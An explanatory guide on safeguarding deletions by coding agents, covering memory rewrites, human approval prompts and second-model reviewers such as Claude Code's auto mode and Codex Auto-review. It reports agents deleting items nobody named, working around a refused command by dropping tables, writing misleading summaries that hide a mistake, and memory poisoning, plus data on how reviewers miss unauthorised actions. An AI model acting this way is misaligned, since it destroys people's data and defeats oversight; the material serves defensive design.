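Independent evidence indicates that repeated rewriting can damage notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 repeatedly revised its notes on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without notes. Its accuracy collapsed as the revisions continued, even though it had the correct solutions every time. On simulated shopping tasks, notes distilled from past attempts also became less useful as they accumulated, while the raw records of those attempts remained useful. A designer who lets a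 model rewrite its notes should therefore keep the transcripts they came from.

### How the note about finance disappears

Suppose the developer mentions during the `orders_test` session that the finance team is using the database for its month-end report. The agent adds this to its notes. That night, a background rewrite merges the notes on all the shop's test databases.

| Stage | What the agent can read | What it suggests |
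|---|---|---|
| During the session | "Finance needs `orders_test` for the month-end report, so leave it up" | Keep the database |
| In the saved note | "`orders_test` is shared with finance" | Ask finance before deleting |
| After the rewrite | "Test databases created by the agent: `orders_test`, `stock_test`" | Safe to delete |

Every version is true. A week later, the developer asks a new session to remove old test databases. The agent finds `orders_test` in its notes, and the harness finds a matching entry in the ownership record, because the agent did create that database. The harness drops it, and finance loses its report.

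If the ownership record exists only in the working history, compaction can remove it too. The agent may then leave its files behind or, more dangerously, guess which files it created.

A summary can also record a decision but omit the reason for it. Suppose the agent kept a 4 GB export because the accountant's program reads it every Friday. If the summary records only that the agent kept the export, the agent may delete it in a later session to free disk space, because it has no record that the program needs the file.

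Pruning can also remove the evidence of a mistake. An agent may drop the wrong table, rebuild it from an old export, and write only "table restored" in its summary, so the developer never learns that three days of changes are missing. The log of a failed command may be the only sign that something went wrong, yet Hao and colleagues give such a log as an example of what to prune. Losing this information also hurts the agent. In the AgentRewind tests, agents without a note about their failed attempt completed far fewer tasks.

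### Keeping rules where pruning cannot reach them

Wang and colleagues propose keeping constraints in a separate register. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into the register, which the harness adds to the end of every summary. The register held 90–95% of the constraints. In a test with two possible answers, the share of responses that obeyed the constraints rose from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to 93–96%. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

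A register that only grows will eventually hold rules that no longer apply. If Yue had approved the deletions, the agent would have had to weigh that approval against a stored order to wait. Each entry therefore needs a way to expire, such as an end date or a later message from the user canceling it. The register also misses 5–10% of constraints, along with any that reach the agent through a file instead of a message.

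A simpler option is always to keep the user's messages word for word instead of summarising them. In one of Wang and colleagues' sets of agent histories, an average of only nine out of about 120 turns came from the user, so keeping them would take little space unless the user had pasted in long documents.

Users can also put rules in a file. After a compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk, so the rules in it return in full. Instruction files in a subfolder return only when Claude next reads a file in that subfolder, and instructions given only in conversation may not return. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file, because longer files take up more of the context and Claude follows them less reliably.

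All of these remedies keep the rule in the model's context, but the model can still break it. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration, and tells users who need to block an action to use a hook, a program that the harness runs before each tool call. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) likewise calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control.

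For `orders_test`, the harness could add a field to the ownership record that lists finance as a user of the database, and block the drop until someone removed that entry, whatever had happened to the notes. A person or a model would first have to turn "leave it up for month-end" into a rule with a name and a date. This works for a database, but not for an instruction like "be careful with anything that looks important".

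### Versions, comparisons and fixed rules

Keeping every version of the notes, for example in Git, lets the developer restore the line about finance. Each version should record when it was written and which session it came from. Notes are so small that years of versions take up almost no space.

Restoring the line doesn't restore the database or show what else the agent did while the line was missing. Finding that out would require the harness to record which notes the model had in its context before each deletion. Ding and colleagues list the ability to roll back affected decisions among the properties stored information should have. They also call rollback the rarest capability in the work they surveyed, so few systems are likely to record what a deleted note had influenced.

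Somebody also has to notice that the line is gone. The harness can help by copying the notes before a rewrite and showing the developer what changed. *cc-janitor* does this for Auto Dream. It checks at intervals for a lock file, which signals that a rewrite is running, and copies the notes when the file appears. If the rewrite changes a note before the next check, the copy will already contain the change. A harness that controls the rewrite can avoid this by copying the notes first.

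Reading the comparison takes time, especially when a rewrite merges 40 notes and may change almost every line. The harness could instead alert the developer only when a rewrite removes a prohibition, a mention of a person or team, or the name of something that still exists. In the example, the rewrite drops the word "finance" while `orders_test` is still running, so the developer would get an alert.

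Fixed rules are more predictable than a model. *cc-janitor*, for example, flags stored permissions with no recorded use in transcripts for 90 days. It keeps deleted sessions and notes in a trash folder for 30 days and requires confirmation before any change. Rules like these can't determine which of two contradictory notes is right, so the user has to decide.

An age limit also works badly for prohibitions. A note not to touch `orders_test` may go unused for 90 days because everyone has obeyed it. A better rule would keep the prohibition only as long as the database exists.

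### Notes that stay too long

Keeping every note can also lead to a wrong deletion, because notes go out of date. Suppose the second note from the session says that test databases are on the server `db-2`. In March, the shop moves its real orders database there. An agent that trusts the note in April may treat everything on that server as disposable. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override newer evidence if the system retrieves the summary more readily. The agent should treat such a note as a hint about where to look, and check the server before acting.

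A note can also be false from the start because someone planted it. If the agent reads a web page saying that databases beginning with `orders_` are always safe to delete, it may save this as a fact. Ding and colleagues point out that a poisoned note can take effect long after the session that created it, when nothing in the current conversation looks suspicious. Recording where each note came from lets the harness treat a claim from a web page differently from an instruction by the developer. It also helps with removing a false claim, because deleting the original note leaves any copies that a rewrite made in other notes.

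Private information is a reason to delete notes sooner. A note may contain a customer's address or a password that the agent needed only once, and if the system doesn't separate users properly, that information may appear in someone else's session. The harness also has to erase it from old versions and backups of the notes, unless the law requires the records to be kept (see "Keeping a record the agent cannot erase").

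Outdated permissions can do more harm than outdated prohibitions. If the agent keeps an outdated permission such as "everything on `db-2` is disposable", the shop may lose its orders, whereas an outdated prohibition only makes the developer answer an unnecessary question. A designer can therefore let permissions expire after a few weeks, and keep prohibitions until a person cancels them or the thing they protect no longer exists.

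## Asking a human before a deletion

The developer may know that `orders_test` will be used in a customer demonstration tomorrow, even though the demonstration isn't in the ownership record or the agent's notes. A permission prompt gives them a chance to stop the agent from deleting the database. Whether they do depends partly on what the prompt shows and how many other prompts they have already answered that day.

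### What the approver needs to see

Besides the developer's knowledge, human approval adds a pause and makes someone responsible for the result. An agent can drop a database a second after deciding to, but an approval prompt holds the command back while the developer thinks. If the developer can't tell what the command will do, approval only delays it and makes the developer the one to blame for the result.

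In the example session, a bare prompt might show nothing but this command:

`psql -c "DROP DATABASE orders_test"`

The command names a database but doesn't show which server it is on, what it contains or who else uses it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and linked 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. Short commands can be as hard to judge as long ones, because a developer who approves `python3 setup.py` approves everything in that script, including any deletions.

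A good request would contain the following, with invented details:

| What the request shows | For `orders_test` |
|---|---|
| Exact target | The database `orders_test`, with its internal ID and the name of the server |
| Count | One database holding 80,500 orders |
| Owner and other users | The agent created it at 10:40 today; the login `sales_demo` opened it at 15:20 |
| Copy | No backup exists; renaming the database instead would keep it recoverable for seven days |

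The third row is the most useful because the name `sales_demo` may remind the developer of tomorrow's meeting. The harness should take these facts from the ownership record and the database server, since an agent that has confused two databases will describe the wrong one. The last row needs particular care because if it wrongly lists a backup, the developer may approve a deletion they would otherwise have refused.

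*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also recommends showing whether an action can be undone and how, with a stronger warning if it can't. The study is based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. When an agent asks to delete something, one interviewee asks it for the reason and, if the deletion is justified, prefers to do it by hand.

The request should not recommend an answer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on automation and warn that people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A large green "Approve" button next to a small grey "Keep" may have a similar effect.

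### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

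The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer, a second model, blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

The reviewer missed 116 commands, and people caught only six of those. If the same people had checked every command the reviewer allowed, the catch rate would have risen from 89% to 89.6%.

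People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic's data from ordinary use show a similar pattern. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off, and 62% of users have at some point either started a session that way or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

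### Does human approval work?

Anthropic concludes that auto mode is safer than a typical user clicking through prompts. This claim is narrower than the claim that approval cannot work, and the study's weaknesses affect both.

The paid testers had none of their own files at stake. A developer may well read a deletion command more carefully when it targets two years of their own work. Anthropic also sells the alternative, and it published the results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose the design. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so a fair judgement also needs the share of safe commands each side refused (see "Using a second model to approve deletions").

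By itself, the 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people review commands carefully. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe and wanted, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The rate for plans is also hard to interpret, because a developer can reject a plan for being clumsy or incomplete without seeing it as dangerous. Still, it suggests that people read plans and form a view of them. That is encouraging for designs in which the agent asks fewer, larger questions, though nobody has shown that the same people would spot a dangerous step inside a plan.

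In another comparison, Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of damage to a production system. But users chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval on because their work is risky.

Testers let about five out of six dangerous commands through even early in a session, so fatigue only partly explains why they stopped just 13.6% overall. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, since those who approve commands without reading them get there sooner.

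Independent surveys do find that people pay less attention over time. Among the 107 respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful, and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. If these self-reports are accurate, a developer who approves 50 test runs without much thought may still stop to check a deletion, at least if the prompt makes clear that it is one.

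In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was similar, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either, since the figure was 70% among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who had not. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more.

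Developers who inspected diffs, which list an agent's changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The link is only a correlation, and careful developers may check both diffs and commands, but it is consistent with the argument for showing people a list of what would be deleted instead of the command.

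The most direct independent evidence is an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. In one group, 34 of the participants had to approve or refuse every action, each described in plain words.

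This group blocked about 60% of the excessive actions, and 22 of the 34 refused the timesheet deletion. They had nothing at stake either, so low stakes alone can't explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. The plain wording probably helped, as did the setting. The test took about 11 minutes and included an unwanted action every two or three prompts, while a developer may see one dangerous deletion in several thousand.

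The difference between a 13.6% and a 60% catch rate is large enough to change a decision. For the database without a backup in the earlier calculation, a prompt prevents $13.60 of expected loss at the lower rate and $60 at the higher rate. After 50 prompts, when the catch rate is 5%, a prompt prevents $5.

### A model of a tired reviewer

If attention runs out, asking about harmless actions can make the dangerous ones less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C requests and then gets steadily worse. After ℓ requests, the catch rate is

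r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of C = 25, the catch rate is still 100% at the 25th request. It falls to 60% by the 45th and reaches its floor of 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied this to 125 hand-labelled agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and varied how many went to the reviewer. With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions, chosen by a risk score, let 42% through. Sending fewer than that let more through, because the harness allowed too many dangerous actions without review.

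Turan assumed the shape of the curve instead of measuring it, and presents the result as a reason to study real people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is also far from what Anthropic observed. But the simulation shows how a harmful deletion could get approved, either through an attack or just because a cleanup is badly organised. If an agent asks separately about 60 temporary files before it asks about the database, the developer may by then be approving requests without reading them.

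### Five ways to ask less often

A designer can reduce the number of questions in several ways, and each needs a rule for silence:

| Arrangement | What the person decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a plan | Whether the whole cleanup makes sense, before any step runs | The agent deletes nothing |
| One batched list | Which of the listed items may go | The harness keeps every item and shows the list again later |
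| Prompts only for irreversible actions | Whether one particular deletion may run | The agent finishes the reversible steps and leaves that item |
| Two-person approval | Two people decide separately | A single approval expires and the data stays |
| A delay for objections | Whether to stop a deletion that the harness has announced | The deletion goes ahead |

A plan is easier to judge than a series of commands because the developer can see how the steps fit together. For `orders_test`, it would show that the agent intends to delete the logs and the database before anyone has looked at the test results. But the agent may depart from the plan once it has approval, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cleaned up three virtual machines that the user had not named. The harness should therefore let the agent delete only the items whose IDs are in the approved plan. It should also check each item for changes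 just before deletion, because a colleague may have added work to the database that the developer never agreed to delete.

Asking about several deletions in one list saves time. The agent in the example proposes to remove the server, the worker, the folder, the database and the notes. At a dollar a question, asking about all five separately costs $5, while one list might cost little more than $1. Mitchell and colleagues also favour reviewing a finished unit of work as a whole, because people can then judge related actions together. But a reviewer may miss the one item that matters if it is number 38 in a list of 40. The harness can put the largest possible losses at the top, group the trivial items into one line, and require a separate choice for anything it can't restore.

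Asking only about irreversible actions gives each remaining prompt more weight, if the harness can identify those actions (see "Making deletions reversible"). But fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. In Yan's experiment, a second group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but their rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that answered every prompt. When the assistant asked to delete the timesheet, 17 of 29 agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the other group.

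Yan can't say why. In the second group, only people who had chosen to be asked about deletions saw the deletion prompt, so the groups are not strictly comparable. Writing a rule may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Choosing "ask" does not by itself prevent a deletion, so a company that never wants an agent to drop a production database should choose "never".

Two-person approval helps less than it seems to if both people are inattentive. If each independently catches 13.6% of the wrong deletions, together they catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. If each catches 60%, they catch 84%. In practice, the second person may assume the first has checked, so the interface should hide the first answer until the second person has given theirs. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who oversees an action should not also benefit from it. For `orders_test`, the developer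 wants to finish the job, so the database server's administrator would make a better second approver than a teammate on the same deadline. Two-person approval takes too much time for temporary files, but not for a database that several teams use.

Announcing a deletion in advance can reach people whom neither the agent nor the developer knows about. If the harness posts on a shared channel that it will remove `orders_test` on Friday at noon, a colleague who needs it for a customer meeting can object. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a shorter delay, with a countdown during which the user can cancel. The deletion goes ahead if nobody responds, so a delay suits data that the harness can still restore afterwards. Everyone may mute the channel if announcements are too frequent, so the harness should send them only for shared resources.

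### Questions that arrive at midnight

In an unattended run, there is usually no one to answer a request for approval. According to Anthropic's engineers, when auto mode has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user what to do, or ends the process if the run has no user interface. Ending the process keeps the data safe, but it may leave a server running and the task half done.

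The harness could instead save the question and let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The developer then finds the request at nine in the morning, when the agent may have finished and its context may be gone. The request therefore has to make sense on its own and include the target, its owner and the state of any backup. The harness should recheck all three after the developer approves, because someone could have started using the database in those nine hours.

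### Letting the model decide when to ask

In the arrangements above, the harness can determine when to ask a human. OpenAI also trains its models to stop and ask on their own. An earlier OpenAI agent used confirmation prompts before critical actions, according to the *Operator System Card*. GPT-5.6 follows OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions and any rules the developer adds. For a cleanup agent, a developer might write: "Ask before dropping any database. Don't ask about files inside the task's own folder."

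If OpenAI finds that a model fails to ask in some situation, it can update the written policy without training a new model. In tests of whether models ask for confirmation when operating a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other confirmations. None of these categories is specific to deletion. The simulated workplace tests described earlier are more relevant to cleanup, and Sol took no destructive actions in them once it had the policy.

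A model could score perfectly on confirmation tests by asking about everything. OpenAI's test for needless requests, described earlier, would catch this. Developers should run both kinds of test on their agents, because an instruction that improves one score may worsen the other. If the instruction "be careful with files" makes an agent ask before it deletes each of its own temporary files, the developer will probably turn off confirmation requests.

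### What a refusal covers

Suppose the developer refuses `DROP DATABASE orders_test`, and the agent instead deletes every table in the database to free the space. It has complied with the refusal of that one command but destroyed the same data. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described something similar. After he refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set.

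Salerno and colleagues propose letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For cleanup, one button could reject only the proposed command, and another could forbid deleting the database by any means. The second would add a block to the ownership record, so the harness could refuse any later attempt to drop the database or its tables. The database's own permissions must also enforce the block, because a script that connects with another login could get round it.

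An approval can also cover more than the person intended. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" while removing temporary files may allow the same command everywhere. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people also click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry. An approval for cleanup should cover only the listed items and expire when the task ends.

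### Measuring a company's own approvers

A company can measure how often its own overseers catch bad requests instead of relying on a catch rate from Anthropic or Yan. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices. For deletions, the harness could occasionally ask the overseer to approve deleting a database that the agent doesn't own, then discard the command whatever the answer.

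Measuring the catch rate takes many trials. If approvers catch 7 of 50 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. Planted requests also use up approvers' attention, which they are meant to measure. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge employees. A company can reduce that risk by recording results for the team as a whole, and by changing the prompts first when the catch rate is low.

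### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A separate article will require organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

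Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. They apply from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

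An agent that tests a shop's orders database would not normally be high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't govern its cleanup. Article 14 could apply if the shop used an agent to sort job applications and let it discard candidates' files. A confirmation prompt that people accept by habit might then be hard to defend as effective oversight, especially if the provider's tests showed that users rarely refuse a dangerous request.

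## Using a second model to approve deletions

A second model is available at any hour and doesn't tire after 50 prompts. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, far more than the people did. But many wrong deletions don't look dangerous. If the agent in the `orders_test` session drops a database that a colleague created, the command looks like ordinary cleanup. The second model then has to judge from limited evidence whether the developer wanted that database deleted.

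### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team customers, some months before it became a default. When the agent requests an action, the harness goes through these steps, according to Anthropic:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading or searching files, along with any that the user has specifically permitted.
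2. Other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If that answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach, not a way round the block.
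5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness returns to manual approval.

In auto mode, the harness ignores permissions that are too broad. Otherwise, a developer who once allowed every Python command would let any Python script delete files without review.

The classifier has more than 20 default rules about what to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to jobs the agent didn't create. It also judges whether the user's request covers the action, and treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

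Agents can also hand work to other agents. If the main agent tells a helper to "delete the old databases", the helper receives this as if a user had written it, so every deletion looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction at handover, when the user's real request is still available for comparison.

### Why the reviewer doesn't get the agent's reasoning

The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the output of its commands. An agent that wrongly believes it owns a database could otherwise convince the classifier of this through its explanations. The harness removes command output because it may contain instructions planted in a web page or file.

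When Anthropic gave the classifier the explanations and outputs as well, it did worse on a set of overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

But without the output, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up. Suppose again that `CREATE DATABASE orders_test` fails because a colleague already has a database with that name. The classifier receives this command and, later, `DROP DATABASE orders_test`, but not the error message. The agent then appears to be deleting its own database, and the classifier may well allow the deletion.

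As with a request to a person, the harness could itself give the reviewer the missing facts: the ownership record marks the creation as failed, the database holds a colleague's data, and no backup exists. Anthropic now does this for some commands. Before `git reset --hard`, for example, the classifier receives the repository's current status, which shows whether there is uncommitted work to lose.

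### Codex's Auto-review

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide, Codex's reviewer acts only when the main agent needs to go beyond the sandbox's file and network limits. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve low-risk actions itself.

The sandbox therefore determines which deletions the reviewer examines. With network access off, an attempt to drop `orders_test` on the company's server would need approval. But the agent might be able to delete the developer's uncommitted work in the project folder without approval, because the sandbox already allows changes there. Auto mode's classifier, by contrast, also reviews shell commands that act inside the project. A designer who uses Auto-review should protect the project folder another way, such as with snapshots.

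*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents the feature as a safer default for coding agents. OpenAI reports that sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it gets. Like the 97% approval rate among people, the 99% rate doesn't show how many requests deserved approval.

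According to OpenAI, a user can override a refusal for one retry of the exact action. The retry still goes to the reviewer, along with notice of the override, and the reviewer can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. For deletions, this is much safer than a "don't ask again" button.

### Anthropic's first figures

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real overeager actions. It reported results for the quick first answer alone and for the full process:

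| Measure | First answer only | With the reasoning step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary actions blocked (false alarms) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions allowed (miss rate) | 6.6% | 17% |

The reasoning step cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. This is probably a good trade for ordinary coding, but it looks worse for irreversible deletions. In the invented example of the database without a backup, the expected loss was $100. Skipping the reasoning step would lower the miss rate from 17% to 6.6% and prevent another $10.40 of that loss. If each extra false alarm leads to a $1 question to the developer, the added cost is about eight cents per deletion. A harness could therefore skip the reasoning step for irreversible deletions and send every blocked one to a person. The false-alarm rate may be higher for deletions than for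 ordinary actions, but even at 100%, the questions would cost less than the loss they prevent.

The 17% figure is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also built the set from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a model may also find harder to catch.

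In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the history on the shared server. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

Anthropic also says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

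### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic later compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious at level 7 or above, and deleting rows from a production database is an example of level 7. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every severity level it tested.

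These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag each mode. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would do slightly worse despite its lower percentage. Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates.

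The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and users with riskier work may have kept manual approval on. But auto mode lets agents run for longer, giving them more chances to do harm in a session, so the comparison could understate its benefit. The figures are compatible with auto mode being safer, but they don't establish that the reviewer is the reason.

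### A stress test with unclear requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose purpose is clear but whose exact limits are not. It measured whether the permission system stops agents that choose the wrong target. Several of the same researchers later wrote *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, which measured how often agents make that mistake.

They wrote 128 requests, 32 for each of four kinds of work:

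- Artifact cleanup means deleting old files, such as build results, from cloud storage.
- Branch cleanup means deleting old branches from a code repository.
- Job cancellation means stopping old jobs on a shared cluster.
- Service restart means restarting unhealthy programs.

The requests varied in how directly they stated the action, how many items they matched, and whether they concerned a low-impact system or a shared, high-impact one. In one version, a user asked the agent to "clean up my stale job for ticket 4812". The cluster also held jobs with nearly the same name that belonged to other people or tickets. A fixed rule based on the ticket, owner and system determined which items each request covered.

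Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks in isolated containers. It took 253 actions that changed something, and another model, Claude Opus, labelled each as authorised or not. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

| Task | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Artifact cleanup | 78 of 84 (92.9%) | 1 of 4 (25.0%) |
| Branch cleanup | 17 of 22 (77.3%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) |
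| Job cancellation | 17 of 32 (53.1%) | 6 of 57 (10.5%) |
| Service restart | 3 of 4 (75.0%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| All tasks | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Some of these actions never reached the classifier. Among those that did, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones, so gaps in coverage explain only part of the result. Artifact cleanup also strongly affects the total. Excluding it, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions (64%).

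The classifier was stricter on high-impact systems. The miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest that the harness could ask for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing.

Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target, and 77.6% when the request was broadest. Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. Still, a command that deletes one branch looks less suspicious than one that deletes ten, even if that one branch belongs to someone else. Requiring agents to delete by exact name prevents accidental deletions caused by a pattern matching too much, but it may also make a wrong deletion harder for the reviewer to notice.

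In this test, auto mode slightly raised the share of tasks that Sonnet 4.6 completed safely, from 29.7% without any permission checks to 32.8%.

### Why 89% caught and 81% missed can both be true

The tester study used plainly dangerous commands, which a reviewer can often reject without knowing who owns what. In the stress test, the danger usually depended on ownership. A reviewer who knows that `orders` is the shop's live database can see that `DROP DATABASE orders` is dangerous, but can't see the danger in `DROP DATABASE orders_test` without knowing that a colleague created that database.

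The 17% miss rate comes from a third group of actions, real mistakes that somebody noticed. Ji and colleagues stress that their 81.0% isn't directly comparable with the 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together.

To get a single miss rate for cleanup, a designer has to estimate what share of wrong deletions is of each kind. If half are plainly dangerous and half depend on unclear authorisation, the reviewer misses about 46% (the average of 11% and 81%). For the database without a backup, it would then prevent $54 of the $100 expected loss, and even at a miss rate of 81% it would prevent $19. The reviewer is therefore worth running in either case, but the shop's expected loss would still be much larger than with a working backup.

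People might not do much better than a second model on unclear requests. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether 106 proposed changes in simulated office tasks were authorised. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and chose "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. But they were judging someone else's request. The developer who wrote "remove the old test databases" can often say at once whether they meant `orders_test`, so it makes sense to ask them when the loss could be large.

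The stress test covers auto mode as it was in April 2026. By August, Anthropic had added rules that the classifier should never override, such as a ban on sending secrets outside the company, and had given it more information about the repository. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and found that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the improvements. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary cleanup mistakes, so the result doesn't show whether the 81.0% figure has also fallen. None of the changes Anthropic lists gives the classifier information about who owns a job or a stored file.

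In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

### Running the command before approving it

A reviewer can judge a command better if it knows what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to remove old build files and build a program again. A file in the project defines what `clean` deletes, so the same command deletes only the build files in one project and the source code and Git history in another.

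Their system, Caper, runs each command in isolation before the reviewer decides:

1. The harness takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what happens, and holds back the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, reads of passwords and similar effects. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record.
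4. A reviewing model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the reviewer allows the command, the harness keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

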